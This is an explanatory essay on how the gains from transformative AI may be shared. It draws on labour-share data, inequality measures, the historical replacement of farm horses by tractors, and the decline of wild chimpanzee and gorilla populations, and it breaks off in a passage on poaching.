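# Who gains from transformative AI, and what happened to other species when humans gained power

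## Who gains from AI, and what it means to lose out

Artificial intelligence (AI) may eventually do most of the work that people now do for pay. Many economists expect this to make the world far richer, perhaps many times richer, but the new wealth could either reach nearly everyone or stay with the people who own the machines. Most households live mainly on earnings from work, the income that AI threatens most directly, and some people could end up worse off than before AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that growth would come "very easily" with powerful AI, and that spreading wealth and political freedom would be the hard part. Writers on the subject often look for clues in what happened to horses, chimpanzees and farmed animals when humans grew rich and powerful.

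### Transformative AI and full automation

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, explained its use of the term in 2016 and later found that most readers underestimated how large a change it meant. The term reminded them of the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a much smaller change. To convey the scale, the foundation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

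Full automation is a more demanding condition, in which machines can do every economically valuable task without human help. AI could transform the economy well short of that point, for instance by taking over most office work while people still built houses and nursed the sick. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses "transformative AI" more narrowly, for systems that let unaided machines outperform people at every valuable task, which is close to full automation as defined here.

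*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay the economist Trammell wrote with Patel, counts an economy as fully automated once capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still hold jobs in that economy, and their pay might even be very high, but production could carry on without them.

### Labour, capital and who owns them

Economists divide national income into the labour share and the capital share. Workers receive the labour share as wages, salaries and benefits, and the capital share goes to the owners of productive assets such as factories, software and the data centres that run AI.

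*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the US labour share at around 60 per cent for more than a century. Narrower and more recent statistics show a decline. In American business outside farming, the share fell from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent at the start of 2026, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) gives 52.7 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Today's AI cannot explain most of that fall, because the share had already dropped below 58 per cent in the 2010s. Economists have also blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the market power of large firms.

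The division of income between labour and capital matters because capital is spread much less equally than labour. Growiec and colleagues point out that everyone has exactly one brain, while people can accumulate capital without limit and pass it on to their children. When income shifts from wages to capital, less of it comes from something nearly everyone has and more from something many people lack. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

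The usual measure of this unevenness is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For income, it is the average gap between every pair of people divided by twice the average income. The US coefficient for income before redistribution is 0.42, which means that the incomes of two Americans picked at random differ, on average, by 84 per cent of the mean. For US wealth the coefficient is 0.75, and for shares in public companies it is above 0.9. Trammell uses these numbers to show that if capital's share of income were close to 100 per cent and every kind of capital paid the same return, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75, the same as for wealth. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

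AI can narrow pay gaps between workers in the same office and still make the country less equal, if the larger gains go to whoever owns the AI. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes research on more than 5,000 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent overall and by about 30 per cent among less experienced and less skilled staff.

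### A smaller share of a larger total

People who argue about whether AI will leave most of humanity behind often have different losses in mind. The mildest is a fall in someone's share of total income, which can happen even as their income rises.

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year in a small economy with a total income of $1 million, a share of 6 per cent. AI then raises total income tenfold, to $10 million, and the worker's pay doubles to $120,000 while prices stay the same. The worker can buy twice as much as before, but their share has dropped to 1.2 per cent, and everyone else's combined income has risen from $940,000 to $9.88 million. The worker would become poorer in absolute terms only if their pay fell below $60,000, or 0.6 per cent of the new total. In general, a person's income falls only if their share shrinks by a larger factor than total income grows.

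Something like this has been happening in the United States on a smaller scale. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation. Although workers gained, their share of output fell to a record low.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share can cause wages to rise. They start from the identity that the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. Automation lowers the share and raises output per worker, so the average wage can rise or fall. They calculate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve industrialised countries they examined.

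That result deserves some caution. It assumes competitive markets, and the two economists accept that workers lose if the labour share falls because dominant firms are using their market power. Their fitted equation also accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the US data. More important here, the identity gives a wage of zero once the labour share reaches zero, however much the economy produces. On their figures, the US share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019, which is weak evidence about what would happen if it fell towards zero.

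### A lower standard of living

An absolute loss means that people can afford less than they could before. This can happen even when money incomes rise, because some goods stay scarce while others become plentiful. Suppose the worker in the example used to spend $15,000 a year on rent and energy. If land and energy prices rise tenfold, in step with total income, the same home and heating now cost $150,000, more than the worker's doubled pay. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a mechanism, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable in an economy that looks wealthy.

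In a milder version that does not assume such an extreme case, Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that spending on AI is already crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing. Data centres employ very few people relative to the capital invested in them, so this shift lowers demand for labour. Krugman expects it to slow wage growth rather than cause mass unemployment, though he considers a fall in real wages conceivable.

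Ordinary people have sometimes gone long periods without gaining or losing much while others prospered. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give a medieval example in their book *Power and Progress*, which MIT News recounts in *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023). Farming and building techniques improved, but elites took almost all of the gains, and British peasants had no net increase in wealth between 1100 and 1300.

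Forecasts for AI differ far more on living standards than on shares. Trammell leaves room for very high wages under full automation, whereas Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions extreme scenarios in which wages collapse to very low levels and stay there. Even then, wages alone would not determine anyone's standard of living, because people can also live on returns from capital or payments from the state. Much of the disagreement about AI is about whether people would receive that income.

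### Losing control over one's own future

Someone can grow richer and still lose any real say in what happens next. Kulveit and colleagues call the slow form of this loss gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions stop needing their work and consent. People now steer their societies openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because governments and companies depend on their labour. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content.

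Countries rich in oil and minerals give some idea of what that could look like. Autor and Kausik note that monarchs or small oligarchies often control such economies, which tend to pay workers a small share of national income and have poor records of democratic freedom. Their counterexample is Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a public fund. The comparison with AI is suggestive but loose. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so the institutions a country has before a windfall may matter as much as the windfall itself.

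Power is already unevenly spread, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but it is far from concentrated in one place. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Hadshar worries that a small group of people could end up in command, because with a vast AI workforce they would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues add the possibility that no human group would be in charge, because competition would push companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI systems.

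Trammell is more hopeful, arguing that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because society would no longer have to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work. People might also keep political power after their labour lost its value, since the ability to cause destruction can force a government to listen. But a government that fears what its citizens could destroy has a motive to watch and restrain them as well as to share power with them.

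The Gini coefficient does not measure this kind of loss. It would be 0 among people who all lived on the same generous allowance from an unaccountable ruler, even if the ruler could stop paying at any time.

### Why the debate turns to animals

Many groups in human history have lost out to more powerful ones, but the powerful nearly always still needed other people. Medieval lords, for example, needed peasants to work the fields. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even the most brutal regimes relied on human beings, which left their subjects some influence and limited how far a regime could neglect their basic needs.

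Animals are the clearest case of a group that lived through another's rise to power without any such guarantee. Horses were indispensable until engines replaced them. Chimpanzees and gorillas were never much use to the human economy and now survive largely at human discretion. AI researchers use the term "gorilla problem" for the possibility that humans could end up in the same position. Farmed animals are still very useful, so humans breed them in enormous numbers.

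One obvious reason to doubt the parallel is that people own property, vote and buy things, which horses never did. The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that human dominance over other species is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, so greater intelligence does not reliably bring control. This is a good objection to the claim that smarter beings always end up in control, but a weaker objection to using animals to study how a group that already dominates treats those it does not need.

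The number of animals is also a separate question from how well each one lives. Suppose farmers turn a breed of 1,000 animals grazing on open pasture into a population of one million in cages. Measured by numbers, the breed has prospered a thousandfold, but every animal in it lives worse than its ancestors did. The reverse can happen too, if a working breed shrinks to a tenth of its numbers and the remaining animals become well-kept pets. Whether that counts as a loss depends partly on whether animals that were never bred can be said to have missed out, which philosophers dispute. Population figures are much easier to find than evidence about welfare, so comparisons with AI tend to rely on them even when welfare is the real concern.

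### Sharing the gains or preventing severe suffering

All this affects whether someone who wants to do good should work on spreading the gains from AI or on preventing severe suffering. Taxes, public ownership or promises by AI companies could spread the gains. Severe suffering is so intense that those who experience it would give up almost anything to end it. Some researchers focus on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth.

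80,000 Hours compares problems by their scale, how few people work on them and how solvable they look. On that basis, Hadshar ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems and counts only a few dozen people working to reduce it. Hadshar still advises most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because the field is young and badly executed plans could backfire.

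The importance of sharing AI's gains more fairly depends largely on which loss is likely. If most people end up with a tiny share of an enormous total and live comfortably on it, a fairer division would do them some good, but it would be hard to rank that above relieving agony. If they face destitution, or rulers nobody can remove, fairer division and relieving agony begin to overlap, since unchecked power has often led to atrocities. The overlap is much smaller for animals, because the policies that Growiec and colleagues survey deal with inequality among humans, and animals cannot receive dividends.

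## How engines replaced horses

Horses resemble human workers more closely than the other animals in this debate do. Their owners fed and housed them in return for their labour, and bred far fewer of them once engines could do it more cheaply. The economist Wassily Leontief, who had won the Nobel prize in 1973, made the comparison famous.

### Leontief's comparison

Leontief (1979) compared workers to horses in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, which drew on testimony to the US Congress earlier that year. Other writers date the comparison to 1966, 1982 or 1983, but the 1966 date is repeated without a quotation from that year. Porter (2016), in *Jobs threatened by machines*, gives a date of about 1981 for Leontief's reply to people who doubted that technology could replace workers: "They replaced horses, didn't they?"

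The 1979 article used horses mainly to make a point about statistics. If the harvest stays the same while tractors replace horses, the harvest per horse rises every year, even as horses become less worth keeping. Output per worker can mislead in the same way. It rises as a telephone exchange dismisses its operators and becomes infinite when the last one leaves. Leontief feared that unemployment caused by machines would become involuntary, whereas earlier generations had taken it willingly as shorter hours. He also acknowledged the objection critics later raised against him, that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and in a democracy they can vote.

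Leontief's September 1982 essay in *Scientific American* argued more broadly that computers were taking over mental work as earlier machines had taken over physical work. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes a passage in which people return to a paradise where nobody needs to work, but starve because without jobs they have no wages. Leontief gave the fullest version of the horse comparison a year later, in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted the chapter. In it, he wrote that workers who lose their jobs in one industry will not necessarily find work in another, any more than horses did. Cutting wages could delay their replacement, he argued, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the switch from horses to tractors, but machines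 would keep improving and rations could shrink only so far.

In Time's *The New Economy* in May 1983, Leontief said, "Human workers will go the way of the horse." A former French finance minister replied that people can adjust. Leontief wanted shorter hours, earlier retirement, longer schooling and state payments to top up wages, but he never proposed stopping the machines. His modelling was less alarming than his interviews. *The future impact of automation on workers*, his 1986 study with Duchin, concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the changeover went smoothly. Their model covered 89 sectors and 53 occupations, according to Hagemann's *Leontief and his German period*.

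Unemployment in the United States was above 10 per cent when the *Scientific American* essay appeared, and Leontief thought each business cycle left it higher than the last. It fell instead, and was at 5.5 per cent or lower for several stretches before 2016. Conversable Economist gives him more credit on pay, since inequality grew and prospects worsened for less skilled workers. People had also predicted the end of the working horse several times before it came, so the failed forecast of mass unemployment is weaker evidence against comparing workers to horses than it may seem.

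### Steam made more work for horses

A horse towing a canal boat can move about 50 times as much weight as a horse pulling a cart. When canal building took off in England around 1750, some observers concluded that the country would soon need far fewer horses for transport. But canals made transport cheaper, so people sent far more goods, and demand for horses held steady or grew.

Railways were a more direct threat. One coach owner wrote in 1831 of "annihilation", and on some routes that was accurate. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, before the railway opened, and by 1833 there was one. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from stations. Local haulage grew so much that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The number of horses per person in England did fall, largely because more of the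 population lived in towns.

In the less urban United States, the number of horses per person was still rising in 1900. The country had 8.6 million horses in 1870, about one for every five people, according to a Microsoft essay on the horse economy. When horse flu spread through the north-east in autumn 1872, streetcars stopped, building sites closed and saloons ran out of beer.

Economists give two reasons for expecting work to survive automation. When a task becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that employment rises, and a machine that takes over one task can create work in related tasks. Both happened with horses for well over a century. A forecaster in 1900 relying on that record would have expected plenty of work for horses in 1950.

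### Counting the decline

Published figures for the American decline are hard to compare because some exclude mules and others exclude animals in cities and mines. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, count both horses and mules on farms and find a peak of 26.7 million in 1918. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, gives a "horse population" of 27.3 million in 1920. The two figures are consistent if Albrecht's includes mules and off-farm animals. Subtracting Olmstead and Rhode's off-farm figure of 2.13 million for 1920 would leave about 25.2 million on farms, a plausible drop from the 1918 peak. For 1910, *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* gives more than 24 million farm horses and mules.

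| Year | Animals (millions) | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | Horses, probably with mules | Albrecht |
| 1870 | 8.6 | Horses | Microsoft |
| 1910 | Over 24 | Horses and mules on farms | *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* |
| 1910 | 3.45 | Animals off farms | Olmstead and Rhode |
| 1918 | 26.7 | Horses and mules on farms | Olmstead and Rhode |
| 1920 | 27.3 | Horses and mules on and off farms | Albrecht |
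| 1960 | Just under 3 | Horses and mules on farms | Olmstead and Rhode |

The number of horses on farms fell by about 89 per cent in the 42 years after 1918. Off farms, where cars and lorries replaced them, the number fell by the same proportion in only 15 years, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

### Why farms took forty years

Early petrol tractors were enormous and modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough and harrow, but they could not weed between rows of growing crops or power the equipment they towed. In a 1915 sales booklet, a tractor maker assured farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs, which was a fair description of the machines then on sale.

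Engineers removed the tractor's limitations one at a time. The Farmall of 1924 could work among growing crops, and it was one of the first tractors with a power take-off, a shaft that drives the machine behind the tractor. Rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling. One manufacturer introduced them on its new models in 1932, and within six years 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

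Many farms kept both horses and tractors during the changeover. In 1940, 53 per cent had horses or mules and no tractor, 19 per cent had both, and fewer than 5 per cent had a tractor and no animals. By 1954, 38 per cent had a tractor and no animals. Earlier historians had found little difference in cost between the two and wondered why tractors replaced horses so slowly. Olmstead and Rhode argue that historians should look instead at what farmers bought when they needed more power, since a farmer who already owned a healthy horse had good reason to keep using it. By that measure, farmers had already turned away from horses by the mid-1920s. Animals usually made up only 15 to 30 per cent of new investment in farm power then, even though only 7 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925.

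Breeders reacted fastest. Olmstead and Rhode divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising one and called the result "Dobbin's q", after a ratio economists use to judge whether new equipment is worth building. When the ratio falls below one, a breeder loses money on each foal. They estimated that a lasting 10 per cent fall in this ratio reduced the number of foals, relative to all draught animals, by roughly 7 to 9 per cent. In most of the important breeding states for which they had records, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) fell by more than two-thirds in the decade after 1915. Because so few foals were born, the average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

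The inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Because horses could be moved between regions, prices also fell where there were hardly any tractors. In one group of southern states, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices had halved since 1920. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part-exchange to the South, so that fewer would be for sale near their customers. Cheap horses then slowed the spread of tractors in the South. Human pay could likewise fall in places where employers have installed few machines, if displaced workers move there looking for work.

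### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other output to do it than anyone else would, even if they are worse at every task. In a 2015 article on the history of technological anxiety, Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth called it "nonsensical" to suppose that robots could have a comparative advantage in every activity, and concluded that most workers would still have useful tasks to do. The first claim is true by definition, but the second is less reassuring than it seems, as a simple example shows.

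Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but each acre ploughed means 5 fewer ton-miles hauled if the horse does it and 10 fewer if the tractor does. The horse therefore has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

Suppose a farmer has one tractor and one horse, needs to plough 3 acres a day and can sell any spare hauling. If the tractor ploughs all 3 acres, that takes three-fifths of its day and leaves time to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor needs only two-fifths of a day for the other two and can haul 30 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, twice what it could haul by itself.

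Whether the farmer keeps the horse depends on the value of those 10 ton-miles and on the horse's upkeep, the cost of keeping it alive and able to work. At 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $1 a day. If upkeep is 80 cents a day, the farmer gains 20 cents a day by keeping it. But suppose so many farmers buy tractors that the price of hauling drops to 6 cents a ton-mile. The horse then adds only 60 cents a day, so the farmer loses 20 cents a day by keeping it, even though it still has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

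The same arithmetic limits what a horse can earn. A horse that ploughs an acre saves a fifth of a tractor's day, so a farmer who can hire another tractor will pay at most a fifth of the tractor's daily rate for the horse's work. This limit falls as tractors get cheaper, but the horse still needs as much food as before. The economist Pascual Restrepo finds a similar limit for people in a model of full automation, where wages end up equal to the cost of the compute that could do the same work.

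An owner can use comparative advantage to decide which job to give a horse he already has, but that job may still earn less than the horse's hay costs.

### The puzzle of cheap feed

Tractors replaced horses even though they also made hay cheaper. A working farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for its feed. American horses and mules needed some 93 million acres in 1915 but only 5 million by 1960, and the rest of that land could grow food for people, dairy cows and beef cattle. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. A horse could still plough as much as its grandparents had, so if the price of its feed fell only as fast as the value of its work, that work should still have paid for its keep.

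Tractors made feed cheaper but did not reduce the other costs of keeping horses, which probably explains much of why farmers gave them up. Suppose a horse's work is worth $120 a year and its upkeep costs $100, half for feed and half for stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time. If tractors halve both the price of feed and the value of the work, upkeep falls to $75 but the work is worth only $60. If feed were the whole cost, upkeep would fall to $50 and the horse would still be worth keeping.

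Official estimates reported by Olmstead and Rhode imply that Americans spent about 1.55 billion hours a year looking after farm horses and mules around 1920, or roughly 60 hours per animal. Farmers also had to feed horses on days when the animals did no work, while an idle tractor used no fuel.

Cheap feed slowed the decline. Along with falling horse prices, it helped keep existing horses competitive for years. But breeders had to feed and care for a foal until it was about three before selling it as a grown horse, and at the new prices they often lost money.

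This part of the horses' history may not apply to people. Tractors lowered the price of hay but had little effect on the price of a stable, while AI could make a much wider range of goods and services cheaper, including some that people need to live. The history of horses is therefore not enough to determine how far wages would fall relative to the cost of living.

### How people differ from horses

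Albrecht, an economist, accepts that if AI were a perfect substitute for human labour, any cost advantage would lead employers to use only AI. He doubts that this will happen across a whole economy. He uses Leontief's method to define the collapse of human work as a state in which no spending pays for human labour at any point in the supply chain. There would be no paid work for waiters, lorry drivers or factory cleaners.

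Before that could happen, AI would have to displace people in every kind of production, and the money saved would have to be spent on things that require no human labour. So far, much of it has been spent on things that do require human labour. Power looms reduced the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that textile employment rose for decades before it fell. American consumers spent most of their money on physical goods in 1929 and now spend about two-thirds of it on services, where workers receive a larger share of the value. Albrecht also finds that workers receive 67 per cent of the value added in the industries that buy the most software, compared with 55 per cent in those that buy the least.

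That last comparison is less persuasive than the others. Industries that buy a lot of software may be ones that always relied on skilled staff, and software was never a general substitute for those staff in the way a 1940s tractor was for a horse. Albrecht's definition of collapse is also very demanding. Even the demand for horse labour had probably not met it by 1960, when almost 3 million horses and mules remained on American farms, and most people would think their prospects ruined long before human work fell to zero.

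Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that AI would be a perfect substitute for people only if it had the same advantage over them in every task. If one system could do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people and AI could both gain by specialising. Economists find that even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other, and Tabarrok thinks AI differs from people more than people differ from one another. In his view, horses were unlucky because engines beat them by about the same margin at everything.

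For decades tractors could plough but not weed, so farms used them alongside horses, much as Tabarrok expects people to work alongside AI. The tractor became a general substitute for the horse after about thirty years of improvements aimed at the jobs it could not yet do. Tabarrok allows for something similar with AI. In his worst case, AI's intelligence stalls while robots improve greatly, which would bring machines closer to human abilities without making the economy much richer. He also admits that specialisation alone does not guarantee good pay, because the things people make could become so plentiful that their prices fall faster than output per worker rises.

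Tabarrok's other arguments are about tools and ownership. People can use new technology, and a farmer with a tractor produces far more than one with a plough and a team of horses. Horses "can't drive a tractor", as he writes, but canals and better harnesses raised their output too. Unlike horses, people can retrain for work nobody has thought of yet, which helps as long as they learn new tasks faster than machines do.

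A sharper difference between people and horses is that people can own capital. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, call this difference critical because it means people can remain economically important even if their labour loses its value. Leontief gave the favourable example of an Iowa farm family. Over fifty years of mechanisation, the family's income from labour hardly grew and may even have fallen, but returns on the machinery it owned more than made up for that, and the family worked shorter hours. However, Conversable Economist points out that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 25–30 per cent to 2–3 per cent over the same period, so about nine in ten of the family's neighbours had left farming. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also warn that ownership of capital has recently become more uneven.

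People spent most of the extra wealth from mechanised farming on things horses could not supply. But Tabarrok expects the owners of AI to spend much of their extra wealth on things human workers can supply, including handmade luxuries and services that law or custom reserves for humans.

### Lasting demand for human-made goods

Albrecht tries to put a floor under that demand. Suppose AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy, including software, law, most medicine and most management. Suppose too that the remaining 15 per cent of spending goes to things such as care for the elderly, live performance and skilled trades, and that human labour makes up at least 30 per cent of their value. The share of all spending that reaches workers is then at least

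0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 per cent.

The multiplication is correct, but the floor depends on two numbers that Albrecht chose for illustration. If spending on human-intensive goods fell to 5 per cent, the same calculation would give 1.5 per cent. Whether workers would be comfortable with a 4.5 per cent share also depends on how much output grows. The labour share in American business is now about 54 per cent, so if it fell to 4.5 per cent, output per worker would have to grow twelvefold to keep average pay where it is.

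The economist Alex Imas, whose work Albrecht summarises, gives a reason the 15 per cent might hold up. As people grow richer, Imas expects them to spend more on "relational" goods, which they value partly for the person who provides them. In experiments, people would pay roughly twice as much for something once they learned that others could not buy it. Exclusivity raised the value of a human artwork by 44 per cent and of an AI artwork by 21 per cent. Albrecht also cites a study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of the long shift between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. If that pattern continues, cheap AI goods will leave people with more money for services.

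Trammell is doubtful in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay that Albrecht treats as the best case against him. AI will keep inventing new products, and each will compete with human-made ones for the same money. A concert also takes up an evening that could be spent on whatever entertainment AI can offer. People who want something scarce can buy beachfront land instead of human labour. As machines become cheaper to build, investment can take a growing share of all spending. Trammell compares human labour with the original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American soda market. Its drinkers stayed loyal, but its share fell below 20 per cent as Diet Coke, Cherry Coke, energy drinks and sparkling water arrived.

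Albrecht replies that new products would have to draw spending away from every human-intensive good at once. That follows from his definition of collapse, but the effect Trammell describes could do great damage without going that far, since a fall from 4.5 per cent to half that level would still leave it above zero.

The experiments measure a real preference, but art is a favourable case for finding it because buyers have always cared who painted a picture. The growth of services is harder to interpret. Patients and diners have paid for human labour partly because nobody could provide the service without it, so past spending doesn't show how much they valued having a person provide the treatment or meal. If a machine could do the job as well, customers' choices between the machine and a person would show this for the first time.

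Horses offer a small test of the same idea, because racing and pony rides require an actual horse. By 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines, almost all of them for recreation, and the number on farms alone was higher than in 1960. Recreational demand had brought the population back to about a fifth of its 1920 size. This is a very rough forecast for people, but it suggests that demand of this kind can last and still be much too small to employ everyone who once had work.

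### Property, votes and breeding

Horses had no claim on the wealth that engines created. If they had owned land, they could have lived on the rent however little their labor was worth. People can own such assets, though many have no net wealth.

Horses also had no vote. In his 1983 chapter, Leontief joked that horses able to join the Republicans or the Democrats would have got a very different deal. The country could easily have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture, he wrote, perhaps by declaring them vital to national defence and charging them to the military budget. Horses did have human allies, such as the Horse Association of America, which campaigned against the tractor in the 1920s and blamed it for farm bankruptcies. But these allies spoke for people who had a stake in horses, and a farmer who switched to a tractor had no reason to ask what became of the animal. Voters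 are in a better position, provided that governments still have to listen to people whose work they no longer need.

Horses also had no say over whether they reproduced. Around 1920 the United States had more than 8 million geldings and only 129,000 stallions, and owners decided which mares would breed. When prices fell, owners stopped breeding horses, and the population shrank to fit the work that remained. Leontief observed in 1979 that a suddenly shrinking human population would also prevent technological unemployment. But nobody decides for people whether they have children, and human lives are too long for a fall in births to shrink the population quickly. Even if births stopped, most people now under 40 would still be alive in forty years. A fall in demand for human labour would therefore leave people needing another source of income.

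### Whether the decline harmed any horse

The population fell from 26.7 million to under 3 million, mostly because fewer foals were born. The drop in births harmed horses only if an animal can lose out by never existing, and even then the loss depends on how good a plough horse's life was.

Many farmers were fond of their horses and kept them after buying a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode report that only 6 per cent of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, though this excludes any that died elsewhere. The proportion rose later in the 1940s and in the early 1950s but stayed below half. Most of the meat became dog and cat food.

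Some of these horses probably gained from the tractor because they were retired to pasture, while others were slaughtered years before they would have died. Each horse's fate depended largely on how fond its owner was of it and how much buyers offered for horsemeat. Most of the decline in the horse population came from fewer births, but that is little comfort to people who worry that AI will replace them as engines replaced horses, because they, like these horses, are already alive.

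## What human power did to chimpanzees and gorillas

People cleared the forests where chimpanzees and gorillas lived, built roads through them and hunted in them, usually without giving the apes much thought. Engines replaced working horses, but wild apes had never worked in the human economy. Apes are therefore a closer parallel than horses to the fear that people could end up at the mercy of machines that have no use for them.

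### How many apes are left

WorldAtlas' *Population And Distribution Of Chimpanzees* gives a figure of about one million chimpanzees in 1900, but this is a guess, because nobody counted them then. Even today, surveyors rarely see the apes they count. They walk through the forest counting the nests that apes build to sleep in, then calculate the number of apes using estimates of how often apes build nests and how quickly the nests rot.

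Better surveys can make a shrinking population appear to grow. Humle, Maisels and colleagues (2016), in *Pan troglodytes, Chimpanzee*, the species' entry on the international Red List of threatened species, cite a 2003 estimate of 172,700 to 299,700 chimpanzees. *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park* gives newer estimates for the four subspecies, which add up to between 380,000 and 458,000. The total is higher because researchers have since found a large population in the north of the Democratic Republic of Congo and newer models also cover the forest between survey sites, not because chimpanzees have recovered. Similarly, *State of the Apes* lists 35,000 gorillas in Gabon for 2000 and about 99,000 for 2013, although their numbers fell by about a fifth from 2005 to 2013.

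*Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018) applied one method to surveys from 59 sites in five countries. It estimated that western lowland gorillas, which make up about 99 per cent of all gorillas, declined by 2.7 per cent a year between 2005 and 2013. It found no statistically significant change in the number of chimpanzees in the same forests. But its estimate of 128,760 chimpanzees had a margin of error from 114,000 to 317,000, so the surveys could have missed a considerable change.

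Western chimpanzees have done worse. According to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*, their numbers fell by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014, and about 52,800 remain. These figures imply 264,000 western chimpanzees in 1990, which is more than the 200,000 or so that researchers in the 1980s estimated for the whole species, so at least one of the numbers must be badly wrong. The decline itself is less doubtful, since the subspecies has disappeared from three of the eleven countries where it once lived.

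Grauer's gorilla, one of the two eastern subspecies, lives only in the Democratic Republic of Congo and has declined by about 60 per cent in some 20 years, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). The other subspecies, the mountain gorilla, has recovered from a very low point. Robbins, Gray and colleagues followed the population in the Virunga mountains through six censuses in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (2011), and *A recent survey shows continued growth* gives the later count. An official told Xinhua that a new census in Uganda points to further growth, though the final results are not yet out (*Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts*, 2026).

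| Population | Earlier number | Later number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees in Ivory Coast | 10,500–12,800 (2000) | About 410 (2007–18) | *State of the Apes* |
| Western lowland gorillas | 449,300 (2005) | 361,900 (2013) | Strindberg and colleagues |
| Grauer's gorillas | Up to 17,500 (mid-2000s, implied by the 60 per cent fall) | Under 7,000 (2026) | Senckenberg |
| Mountain gorillas in the Virungas | 254 (1981) | 604 (2015) | Robbins and colleagues; *A recent survey shows continued growth* |
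| All mountain gorillas | Under 620 (1980s) | 1,063 (2015–18) | Senckenberg; Xinhua |

### Why the numbers fell

Every country with wild chimpanzees bans killing them, yet Humle and colleagues rank poaching as the greatest threat to most chimpanzees. Hunters usually shoot chimpanzees they come across by chance, though some seek them out because a chimpanzee provides more meat than a small antelope. Farmers kill chimpanzees that raid crops, and traffickers sell the orphaned infants as pets. Chimpanzees also die in wire snares that hunters set for other animals.

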